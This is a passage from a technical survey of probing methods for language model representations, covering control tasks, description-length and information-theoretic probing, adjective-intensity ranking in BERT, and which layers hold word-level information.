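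The best way to randomise labels for a control depends on the shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success or failure from a model's hidden states. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

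Shuffling labels among all the examples is a much weaker check. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that a three-way probe trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.332, almost exactly chance. This result makes it unlikely that the test answers leaked into training, but it is little evidence about memorisation, because labels shuffled this way follow no pattern that even a powerful probe could use on new examples.

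### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn random labels, since the model has never seen them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that learning these labels also depends heavily on the model. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to label and read the answer from its next-token prediction, instead of training a classifier on its vectors. They kept GPT-2's parameters fixed and trained only a prefix, equivalent to 200 artificial tokens in front of the text.

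They compared this method with two ordinary probes on both pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Probe | Pretrained, real tags | Pretrained, random tags | Reset, real tags | Reset, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer classifier | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

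On the reset model, which has no learned knowledge, the prefix barely beats always answering with the most common tag (12.58 percent), while the classifiers learn much more of the task by themselves. This suggests that the prefix is the best probe, even though it has the lowest selectivity on the pretrained model, at 19.8 compared with 40.8 for logistic regression.

Resetting the model cut accuracy on random tags from 74.48 to 7.66 percent for the prefix, so this accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. To learn the random tag for *dog*, a probe first has to recognise *dog*, and a pretrained model makes that easier.

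Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing classifiers that receive the same vectors. Between layers, it can change because word identity has become harder to read. From ELMo's first layer to its second, accuracy fell by 6.0 points on random tags and by 0.6 on real tags. Selectivity is higher in the second layer only because accuracy on random tags fell, so the increase doesn't show that parts of speech have become easier to read.

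### Minimum description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe does at the end of training, but not how hard the task was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both together by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so Alice needs few bits when the probe is confident and right, and many when it is confident and wrong.

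In the version called online coding, they proceed as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its starting values and how to train it.
2. Alice sends a small first block of labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. Bob has an identical probe, so he can decode it.
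5. They repeat the last two steps, with more training data each time, until Bob has every label.

The total length in bits is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ(block i+1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next block. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 50 and 100 percent of the data.

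In an invented example, eight adjective pairs are each labelled by whether the first or second word is stronger. The first two labels take 1 bit each to encode. A probe trained on them gives the next two correct labels a probability of 0.7, so they take 0.51 bits each. After training on the first four pairs, it gives the last four correct labels a probability of 0.9, so they take 0.15 bits each. The total is 2 + 1.03 + 0.61 = 3.64 bits, compared with 8 without a probe. If the labels were random and every pair contained new words, the probe could do no better than 0.5 on average, and the labels would still take about 8 bits or more to encode.

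Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags and a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is the word vector before ELMo adds any context.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

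At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a word like *love* always has the same random tag, while its real tag depends on whether it is used as a noun or a verb, and a vector without context doesn't contain that information. But the description length for the random tags is nearly twice as long. The probe has to be trained on each word before it can predict that word's random tag, whereas what it learns about some nouns helps it predict the real tags of others. Description length can therefore distinguish a regularity from memorised answers even when accuracy is similar.

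Description length also depends less on arbitrary choices than accuracy does. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy changed with the random seed, the number that sets a probe's starting values, while their description lengths stayed well apart.

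Voita and Titov's second version, variational coding, counts the bits needed to describe the probe and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. At layer 0, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

A short code doesn't identify which regularity the probe uses. The probe could be using the adjectives' rarity instead of their intensity, and ruling that out requires a comparison with word frequency, as in conditional probing.

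### What it means to encode a property

A more basic objection is that any representation that identifies the word already contains everything a probe could look for. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from mutual information, the amount by which a representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

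H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else about that sentence. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, it can't add information about the label:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

BERT almost certainly gives every sentence different vectors. If it does, the vectors determine the sentence, so the two sides are equal. An untrained network's vectors would also contain all the information in the sentence if they were different for every sentence.

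On a given half-scale, an adjective's place in the order of intensity depends only on which word it is. The random vectors in Vulić and colleagues' experiment, or even the words' spellings, therefore contain as much information about the order as BERT does. In this sense, any representation that distinguishes *good* from *great* encodes intensity, just as BERT does.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can train, because a less accurate one only underestimates the amount of information. They also object to penalising memorisation, because learning a language includes memorising words. A lookup table solves the control task without any trained parameters.

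An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows why mutual information is not enough. They estimated how much multilingual BERT adds to fastText for predicting parts of speech in 11 languages. In English, 0.39 of the original 3.61 bits of uncertainty remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. In six languages, the estimate for BERT was no better than for fastText. Yet BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information as fastText's, because a BERT vector identifies the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The probe had too little data to extract all of it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

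Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one way to define it. They first fix a family V of functions that an observer may use, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains is the average cost in bits of the best predictor f in that family:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) for any f in V

Usable information is the reduction in this cost when the observer can see X:

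I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. The message contains almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the code, so decrypting it creates usable information. A language model can do something similar by turning a sentence into vectors from which a simple probe can read a property. If V includes every possible function, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information and the inequality applies again.

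This answers the objection, but it makes every claim relative to a family of probes. "Layer 9 encodes intensity" would have to be restated as, for example, "a linear probe can read intensity from layer 9 more easily than from the word's static embedding". The amount of training data also matters, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) includes it in the measure.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the usual estimate also assumes the training and test data come from the same distribution. Testing a direction from DEMELO on CROWD violates this assumption, so the resulting accuracy is evidence that the order is decodable but doesn't measure usable information in the strict sense.

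### Which probes are justified

Usable information leaves open which family of probes to choose. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive an answer from the fact that two models can behave identically and still have different vectors. A language model's last step computes a score for every possible next token as a weighted sum of its final vector, plus a constant. If someone replaced each final vector h with

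h′ = Ah + b

where A is an invertible matrix and b a fixed vector, they could adjust the weights and constants so that every score stayed the same. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard conditions, the final vectors of two models with identical scores can differ only in this way.

They argue that a probe's success should not depend on which of these equivalent versions a researcher uses. If a family of probes contains one that reads a property from h, it should also contain one that gives the same results from h′. They add that the family should be shallow, which they define as a finite-dimensional linear space of functions. Apart from the trivial family that always outputs zero, the only families that meet both requirements consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 gives quadratic probes, which can also use products of two numbers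 in the vector.

Quadratic probes can detect some properties that linear probes can't. In a synthetic test where the label depended on whether two hidden features were equal, linear probes got 50.1 percent right and quadratic probes got 100 percent.

This result depends largely on the definition of "shallow". A neural network with a hidden layer also meets the first requirement, because its first layer can absorb the change from h to h′. It fails only because its possible outputs do not form a finite-dimensional linear space. The argument supports linear probes as a principled choice, but someone who accepts a different limit on complexity could still defend a small network. The proof also covers only the final layer, while most of the best adjective rankings come from earlier layers. Lee and Kondor expect that middle layers may allow other families.

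The requirement reveals a weakness in ranking adjectives by cosine. In the earlier invented example, *beautiful* was (4, 2), *good* was (1, 1) and the intensity direction was (0, 3), which gave cosines of 0.45 for *beautiful* and 0.71 for *good*. Subtracting 3 from the second number of every vector changes *beautiful* to (4, −1) and *good* to (1, −2). A model could offset this shift in its last step without altering its output. The intensity direction stays at (0, 3) because it is calculated by subtracting vectors, which cancels the shift. But the cosines become −0.24 for *beautiful* and −0.89 for *good*, so their order reverses. The same could happen to two adjectives on one half-scale if they differ in more than intensity.

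A score that avoids this is

score(a) = (v(a) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ d

Here μ is the average vector over a large sample of text, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how the dimensions vary together. Replacing every h with Ah + b leaves this score unchanged. Standardising each dimension separately, as Timkey and van Schijndel did, corrects for shifts and differences in scale but not for a matrix A that mixes dimensions.

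### Swapping the strong and mild labels

The difference-vector method trains no classifier and takes its direction from other words, so it can't memorise the answers as the classifier with random vectors did. But Garí Soler and Apidianaki use human labels to pick the strong and mild words. A permutation control would show how much of the score depends on those labels.

For each of the N source half-scales, flip a coin. On heads, keep the labels. On tails, swap them, so that *pretty* counts as the strong word and *gorgeous* as the mild one. This only reverses the sign of that half-scale's difference vector:

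d* = (1/N) × Σ εₛ d(s), where each εₛ is +1 or −1

Everything else stays the same, including the sentences and the test words. The researcher ranks the test adjectives with d*, records the accuracy of the best layer, and repeats the procedure perhaps a thousand times. Choosing the best layer again in each round gives the control the same advantage that the real method has.

For a single layer, the average control score is known in advance. Reversing every sign in a set of coin flips reverses every ranking, so the reversed set gets right exactly the pairs the original got wrong, apart from ties. The average is therefore half the share of pairs that aren't tied, or about 0.44 on DEMELO, 0.43 on CROWD and 0.50 on WILKINSON. Taking the best of 12 layers raises these figures somewhat.

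The spread of the control scores is harder to predict, and it could be wide even if the real direction measures intensity well. Suppose each difference vector is a component shared by all half-scales plus its own noise. Random swaps rarely balance exactly, so about 1/√N of the shared component usually remains. Averaging reduces the noise by the same factor, so a swapped direction is roughly as good as one from a single pair of words, though it points backwards half the time. Since *awesome* minus *good* alone scores 0.653 on DEMELO, many swapped directions might score above 0.6, and as many below 0.3.

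A more informative version swaps the labels on exactly half of the source half-scales, which cancels most of the shared component every time. It doesn't give an exact significance level, because the real labelling is not one of the possibilities it samples, but its results are easier to interpret:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Half-swapped directions score near the expected average, and the real one scores far above them | The labels produce the ranking, so the source half-scales share something that carries over to new words |
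| Many half-swapped directions score as well as the real one | Chance and the choice of layer could explain the real score |
| Coin-flip swaps produce one cluster near the real score and another near its mirror image, while half-swapped directions stay near the average | The shared component is strong enough to recover from a few labels, as the single-pair result suggests |

Swapping labels can't test a direction that comes from one pair, because there are only two possible labellings and the second just reverses the ranking. With the five pairs that Garí Soler and Apidianaki combined, there are 32 labellings, so the lowest possible significance level is 1/32, or about 0.03.

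None of these results would show that the shared component is intensity. If the strong word is usually rarer, swapping the labels at random scrambles rarity along with intensity. To separate the two, we have to choose which labels to swap based on word frequency.

A researcher could take the quarter or so of half-scales in which the strongest adjective is more frequent than the mildest, such as the one from *soft* to *silent* if *silent* proves more common than *soft*, and match each with a half-scale that has an equally large frequency difference in the usual direction. If DEMELO follows the general pattern, this gives about 44 half-scales, before removing those that share words with the test set. The same words then yield two directions:

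- With the correct labels, the differences in intensity add up and the differences in frequency cancel.
- With the labels swapped on every half-scale whose strongest word is more frequent, the "strong" word is always the rarer one. Now frequency adds up and intensity cancels.

The most revealing test pairs are those in which the stronger word is more frequent, because intensity and rarity predict opposite orders for them. CROWD has about 80 such pairs. The correctly labelled direction contains information about intensity that rarity can't explain if it orders most of these pairs correctly and the swapped direction gets most of them backwards. It probably measured mostly rarity if it drops to chance on them while the swapped direction ranks all of CROWD about as well as word frequency does. If both directions are near chance on these pairs, 44 half-scales may be too few to give a clear direction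 of either kind.

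## In which layers is word meaning found?

Two studies of BERT from 2020 seem to conflict. Garí Soler and Apidianaki concluded that the knowledge needed to rank adjectives is mostly in the higher layers, while Vulić and colleagues concluded that word-level meaning is mostly in the lower ones. Both used the same 12-layer model for English.

The adjective result holds across most of the tests. Garí Soler and Apidianaki tested 36 combinations of intensity direction, sentences and test dataset. The best layer is in the upper half of the model (layers 7 to 12) in 32 of them, and among the last four layers in 26. Of the four combinations with a lower best layer, one peaks at layer 1, but all the layers scored about the same in that test. When the intensity direction is *awesome* minus *good*, accuracy improves after layer 3 and peaks in one of the last four layers.

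Vulić and colleagues found an equally clear pattern in the opposite direction. On a word similarity test, vectors averaged over the lower layers scored 0.561, compared with 0.218 for those averaged over the top six.

### Reading word meaning from single layers

Vulić and colleagues used BERT's layers to compute static embeddings, with one vector per word, for the 100,000 most frequent words in each of six languages (English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish). They either gave BERT the word alone or averaged the word's vectors over 10 or 100 sentences. They used the vectors in five tasks, including predicting relations such as synonymy.

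The similarity task used 1,888 word pairs that people had rated, and the score was the Spearman correlation between these ratings and the cosines. The analogy task was to find the word that relates to *c* as *b* relates to *a*, and the predicted answer was the word whose vector was closest to c − a + b. For translation, the team learned a mapping between the vectors of two languages from 5,000 word pairs and tested it on 2,000 others. The fifth task was to find relevant documents in another language.

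The table gives some of the single-layer scores, with vectors averaged over 100 sentences. Layer 0 is the starting vector, before BERT adds any context.

| Layer | Similarity, English | Similarity, Finnish | Analogies, English | Translation, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.503 | 0.445 | 0.220 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.445 | 0.293 | 0.379 |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.430 | 0.293 | 0.394 |
| 6 | 0.459 | 0.421 | 0.240 | 0.373 |
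| 8 | 0.402 | 0.374 | 0.199 | 0.311 |
| 10 | 0.362 | 0.333 | 0.189 | 0.273 |
| 12 | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.229 | 0.287 |

The team published such layer-by-layer scores for nine combinations of task and language. In all nine, the best single layer is between 1 and 5.

### Why the two studies disagree

The scores of 0.561 and 0.218 exaggerate the contrast between lower and upper layers because they come from giving BERT each word alone. When the team averaged over 100 sentences, single layers in English scored 0.50 on average in the lower half and 0.39 in the upper half. In Finnish, the averages were 0.44 and 0.34. The comparison is inexact because the isolated-word scores also cover Russian and Chinese and come from vectors averaged over several layers. Still, the upper layers seem to do especially badly without a sentence, which is unsurprising for a model trained on running text.

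The lower layers also score higher when layers are tested one at a time, so averaging over layers does not explain the disagreement. In every task, the best average scored higher than any single layer, though in English similarity the gain was only from 0.513 to 0.518. Vulić and colleagues conclude that knowledge about words is spread over several layers but is strongest in the lower ones.

The choice of sentences could matter more. The adjectives on a half-scale share their ten sentences, while in the similarity task every word has its own. Vectors in the upper layers vary more with context, so differences between the sentences should distort them more. But using 100 sentences instead of 10 improved the scores only slightly, which suggests that random variation between sentences is not the main problem. More sentences would not remove a systematic difference, such as one word occurring mostly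 in legal texts and the other in speeches.

The geometry of the vectors probably explains part of the drop in similarity. A few dimensions dominate the cosines in BERT's upper layers, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising the vectors brought later layers level with the middle ones on a similar test. But the relation task uses a trained network, which can learn to give a dominant dimension little weight, and its scores also levelled off or fell when the average included layers up to 10 or 12.

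The most plausible explanation is that the tasks need different information. Similarity depends on everything two words have in common, while ranking compares words with similar meanings on one property. A layer in which overall similarity has become hard to read could therefore still separate *good* from *great*.

The analogy task subtracts vectors, as the difference-vector method does, yet its best layers are 2 and 4, so subtraction alone does not favour the upper layers. But an analogy requires finding one exact word among 100,000, while a ranking only requires ordering a few words that someone has already grouped.

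A 2021 result also fits the idea that general properties of adjectives can still be read from the upper layers. Garí Soler and Apidianaki used classifiers to separate scalar from relational adjectives. The classifier that used the whole BERT vector did best at layer 9, and the one that used only the cosine with *good* did best at layer 10. A direct test would run the ranking and similarity tasks on the same adjectives in the same sentences, with standardised vectors.

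### Best layers in four languages

The best layer varies much more in the 2021 rankings, which cover French, Spanish and Greek as well as English. The table gives the layer with the highest pairwise accuracy in the model trained for each language. The intensity direction comes from either the single pair *perfect* and *good* (or its translation) or the other dataset.

| Language | DEMELO, single pair | DEMELO, other dataset | WILKINSON, single pair | WILKINSON, other dataset |
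|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| French | 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Spanish | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Greek | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Garí Soler and Apidianaki observe that the French and Greek models generally do best in earlier layers. They infer that the information needed for ranking is at different depths in different languages. But the early peaks are clear only on DEMELO. On WILKINSON, the Greek model does best at layers 8 and 10. The Greek scores on DEMELO were also no better than ranking by word frequency, so a peak there is weak evidence about intensity.

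Small changes in method can greatly change which layer works best. On English WILKINSON, the single pair works best at layer 1 and the direction from DEMELO at layer 10 when the vectors leave out the last piece of any adjective that BERT splits. When the researchers included all the pieces, the best layer became 7 for the single pair and 6 for the DEMELO direction. The accuracies stayed the same, at 52 of 61 pairs for the single pair and 56 for the DEMELO direction. On French WILKINSON, the best layer is 7 by pairwise accuracy and 2 by Kendall's tau.

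With so few pairs, several layers can easily score within one or two correct answers of each other, and the "best layer" is then nearly arbitrary. The 2020 finding is better supported because it comes from many tests that mostly agree. But these tests reuse the same three datasets and one model, so they are far from 36 independent confirmations.

### The pipeline claim

Garí Soler and Apidianaki see their 2020 result as agreeing with the well-known claim in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) that BERT's layers follow the order of steps in older language-processing software. Such software first labelled parts of speech, then worked out the grammatical structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

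Tenney and colleagues trained probes for eight tasks, mainly on the larger BERT model, which has 24 layers. They kept BERT's parameters fixed and located each task with two measures. For the first, the probe receives a weighted sum of all the layers and learns the weights during training:

h = γ × Σ s(ℓ) h(ℓ)

Here s(ℓ) is the weight of layer ℓ, the weights add up to 1, and γ adjusts the overall size. The centre of gravity, Σ ℓ × s(ℓ), is the average layer the probe draws on.

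The second measure is cumulative. The researchers train one probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, then record how much each new layer improves the score:

Δ(ℓ) = score(layers 0 to ℓ) − score(layers 0 to ℓ−1)

The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers from 1 up, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

The two measures can give quite different answers, as in this invented model with four layers:

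| Layer | Accuracy, this layer alone (%) | Accuracy, layers up to this one (%) | Gain | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | – | 0.05 |
| 1 | 74 | 75 | 15 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 82 | 85 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 87 | 89 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 84 | 90 | 1 | 0.25 |

The four measures give different results for the same model and task. The centre of gravity is 0.10 + 0.40 + 1.20 + 1.00 = 2.7, and the expected layer is (15 + 20 + 12 + 4)/30 = 1.7. The best single layer is 3, and the largest gain comes at layer 1.

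Tenney and colleagues found a similar gap in BERT. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7 of 24, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They suggest that a probe can guess many easy cases from shallow cues in the early layers, but that hard cases need later ones. Both measures still put the tasks in the same order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference.

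The order holds only on average, and a step that usually comes later can correct an earlier one. In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled *toronto* as a place. After they identified it as the thing that someone "smoked", they changed the label to an organisation, the sports team.

This study gives the adjective result less support than it may seem to. Its semantic tasks test how words in a sentence relate to each other, such as who did something to whom, but not how a word's meaning compares with that of its near-synonyms. The semantic tasks were also the hardest to locate in particular layers, and for two of them the learned weights were almost equal across all the layers. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT represents semantic information poorly or whether that information is more spread out across the layers.

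### Differences within a task

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis with a Dutch BERT model and multilingual BERT. They found roughly the same order of tasks, with the highest weights in layers 5 to 9 of 12. Multilingual BERT always peaked earlier than the Dutch model. In the adjective rankings, it peaks earlier than the single-language model only in some cases. In English, it peaks earlier on DEMELO, at layers 4 and 3 instead of the English model's 9 and 6. In French, it peaks later than the French model on DEMELO but earlier on WILKINSON.

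De Vries and colleagues then looked more closely at part-of-speech tagging. They trained 26 probes, one for each layer of both models, and examined the 1,720 test words that at least one probe got wrong. Scores for closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, rose until about layer 6 and then mostly stayed level. Scores for adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers. Probes on the Dutch model mislabeled the adjective *Duitstalig* ("German-speaking") as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, but got it right in the layers before and after.

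Accuracy on one task can peak at different layers for different kinds of word, and a single average hides this. The results for adjectives also suggest that different properties of the same word can become easier or harder to read at different depths. In the upper layers, it becomes harder to tell that a Dutch word is an adjective, but it seems to become easier to tell how intense an English adjective is. This is only a hint, because the languages, models and probes all differ. De Vries and colleagues recommend combining several layers instead of choosing the best one.

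Evidence for differences between layers also comes from a test that uses no trained probe. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, examined which words BERT predicts for a masked position at each layer. They report the same layer-by-layer pattern as probing studies, so the pattern is unlikely to come entirely from what probes learn in training.

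### Where scores rise and where they peak

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that researchers should look for the layer that adds the most information instead of the layer with the highest accuracy. The reasoning comes from software that works in steps, where the part-of-speech tagger is the stage at which the tags first appear, however long the program keeps them afterwards.

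Their measure adapts conditional probing. One probe receives the vectors from a layer and the layer before it, and the other receives only those from the layer before:

gain(ℓ) = accuracy(layers ℓ and ℓ−1) − accuracy(layer ℓ−1)

They then divide each positive gain by the sum of all the positive gains. A simpler version measures each gain as the difference in accuracy between neighbouring layers. In the invented model above, single-layer accuracy rises by 14, 8 and 5 points and then falls by 3. Layer 1 therefore accounts for 14/27 (52 percent) of the gains, although accuracy peaks at layer 3.

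Kunz and Kuhlmann tested seven BERT models, each for a different language. They compared words used as their most frequent part of speech with words used as a different one, such as a word that is usually a noun but serves as a verb. They also used probes to find a word's grammatical head (the word it depends on) and the head of that head. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Task | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of gains in layers 1–3 |
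|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Unusual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Head | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Head of the head | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy peaks in the models' middle layers, but most of the gains come in the first three layers. Unusual parts of speech need more context, and accuracy on them peaks later than on usual ones. But their largest gain comes earlier than that of usual ones, usually in layer 1, where BERT first combines words with their context.

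The results also varied between models. For unusual parts of speech, accuracy peaked at layer 4 in the Finnish model and layer 11 in the German one. Kunz and Kuhlmann do not attribute this difference to the languages, because the models also differ in training data and some training details. The same caution applies to the early peaks for French and Greek adjectives.

Adjective ranking may not follow the pattern of early gains. Ranking adjectives by cosine similarity to *awesome* minus *good* becomes more accurate mainly after layer 3, later than most of the grammatical tasks. This method isn't trained, so it can't adjust to changes in geometry between layers. The late rise could therefore mean that intensity becomes easier to detect with this method, without BERT adding any information about it.

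### Why a peak does not show where information enters

Because each layer adds to the vector it receives, the vector after layer ℓ is, apart from rescaling,

h(ℓ) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(ℓ)

where u(i) is what layer i adds. A probe may therefore read information in u(1) best long after it arrived.

An invented example shows how this can happen with adjectives. The first number in each vector stands for intensity and the second for everything else. After layer 1, *warm* is (1, 1) and *hot* is (2, 4). Their cosines with the intensity direction (1, 0) are 0.71 and 0.45, so the method wrongly ranks *hot* below *warm*. Layer 2 leaves *warm* unchanged and adds (0, −3) to *hot*, which becomes (2, 1). The cosine for *hot* rises to 0.89, so the method now correctly ranks it above *warm*.

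Accuracy on this pair goes from 0 to 100 percent at layer 2 because that layer removes something that was obscuring the difference in intensity. It adds nothing to the intensity of either word. A ranking by dot product would have been right from layer 1, with 1 for *warm* and 2 for *hot*. The layer at which information seems to appear therefore depends on the read-out. A layer can also lower the score without changing the intensity part, by adding enough unrelated material.

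Measuring gains instead of peaks does not solve this problem, because a gain can also come from making old information easier to read. Kunz and Kuhlmann add that the connections that carry vectors forward let information skip layers. If information became readable, then unreadable, then readable again, their measure would count it twice.

A researcher could look at the additions themselves. For *gorgeous* and *pretty* in the same sentence, the difference along the intensity direction *d* after layer ℓ is the sum of the differences that each step contributed:

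d · [h(ℓ, gorgeous) − h(ℓ, pretty)] = Σ d · [u(i, gorgeous) − u(i, pretty)]

The sum runs from the starting vectors, counted as u(0), to layer ℓ. The largest terms would show where the difference along *d* enters. The result would be approximate in BERT because BERT rescales the vector after each addition. It would still depend on the choice of *d*.

### Word identity in newer models

More recent studies cover left-to-right models, but they mostly test whether a probe can identify the word a vector belongs to. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in six languages. One probe predicted a word's lexeme, the base form shared by *walk* and *walked*, and another predicted its inflection, such as plural or past tense.

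Linear probes could identify inflection from every layer, with about 90 to 100 percent accuracy for English. Lexeme accuracy started at 80 to 100 percent and fell with depth, most steeply in BERT and similar models and least in the large left-to-right ones. In Turkish, lexeme accuracy fell from about 95 to 25 percent.

The two tasks also differed in selectivity, which was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes. Li and Subramani take the low selectivity for lexemes to mean that surface correlations explain most of the high lexeme accuracy in early layers. But high selectivity is difficult to achieve on the lexeme task because the task closely resembles the control with random labels. Nothing about *walk* helps a probe predict the lexeme of *jump*, so in both the lexeme task and the control, the probe mainly has to recognise the word.

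Falling lexeme accuracy therefore shows that word identity becomes harder to read, not that word meaning is lost. Li and Subramani also point out that there are far more lexemes than inflections and that rare words cause many of the errors, so the difficulty of the lexeme task may explain part of the gap.

Intensity resembles inflection in that many different words can share the same degree of it. If models treat the two alike, intensity could stay readable in upper layers where word identity has faded, which would fit the English adjective results. But Li and Subramani did not test intensity, and the grammatical categories closest to it, comparatives such as *warmer* and superlatives such as *warmest*, were among those with the most errors.

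They also compared the full vector at each layer with the output of attention alone. In the middle layers, probes identified the lexeme with 60 to 90 percent accuracy from the full vector but only about 20 to 40 percent from the attention output. This suggests that the model carries much of a word's identity forward from earlier layers rather than adding it again through attention at each layer. Some of this information could also come from the multi-layer perceptrons, whose output is part of the full vector.

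Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found a less regular pattern in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They trained linear probes to recover the input token from each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models that produce vectors for search and comparison. The token was easy to recover in the first layers, hardest around the middle, easier again in later layers, and then harder near the end.

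This seems to conflict with the steady decline Li and Subramani describe. The studies used different models and probes, and one predicted exact tokens while the other predicted lexemes. Li and Subramani's main curves are also averages over groups of models, which could hide a dip that occurs at a different depth in each model.

Rizwan and colleagues tested sentence vectors from each layer. In classification, retrieval and similarity tasks, scores rose at first, fell in the middle layers and recovered near the top. Scores for reranking search results did not dip in the middle layers, and clustering scores mostly improved with depth. For several kinds of task, then, the same middle layers were poor at both word identity and sentence meaning, which would not be expected if layers simply exchanged word identity for meaning.

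Another of their tests used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. A layer passed if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the vector for the third sentence. On the harder of two datasets, even the models built for comparing meanings often failed when the third sentence changed only a relation or an attribute such as colour or size. Shared words still influenced the vectors in the upper layers.

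None of this shows which layers of a left-to-right model would rank adjectives best, and BERT is a poor guide. BERT's last layer has to identify masked words, which may be why its English similarity and analogy scores recover slightly at the top. In a left-to-right model, the final vector for *hot* in "the soup is hot" is instead used to predict what comes next, such as a full stop or *and*, so the intensity of *hot* matters only as far as it affects that prediction.

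Li and Subramani found that one direction accounts for most of the variation between vectors in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The largest values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model. A tiny relative difference between two adjectives along that direction could outweigh everything else in their difference vector. Without standardised vectors, a low ranking score in those layers would be weak evidence about intensity.

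## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

A model might not use everything a probe can read from its vectors. In the earlier invented example, *pretty* was (4, 1) and *gorgeous* was (4, 4), with intensity as the second number. If the next layer doubles the first number and ignores the second, it outputs 8 for both words. The probe still separates the two words every time, even though the difference between them doesn't affect the model's output.

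A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W gives the same output for h and h + v if Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

Most differences between vectors have little effect on a real model's predictions, though few have none. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how much small changes to a vector alter the next-token predictions of four left-to-right models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 percent of the vector's dimensions, accounted for most of the sensitivity, and these directions changed from one text to another.

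### Properties that could not help with the task

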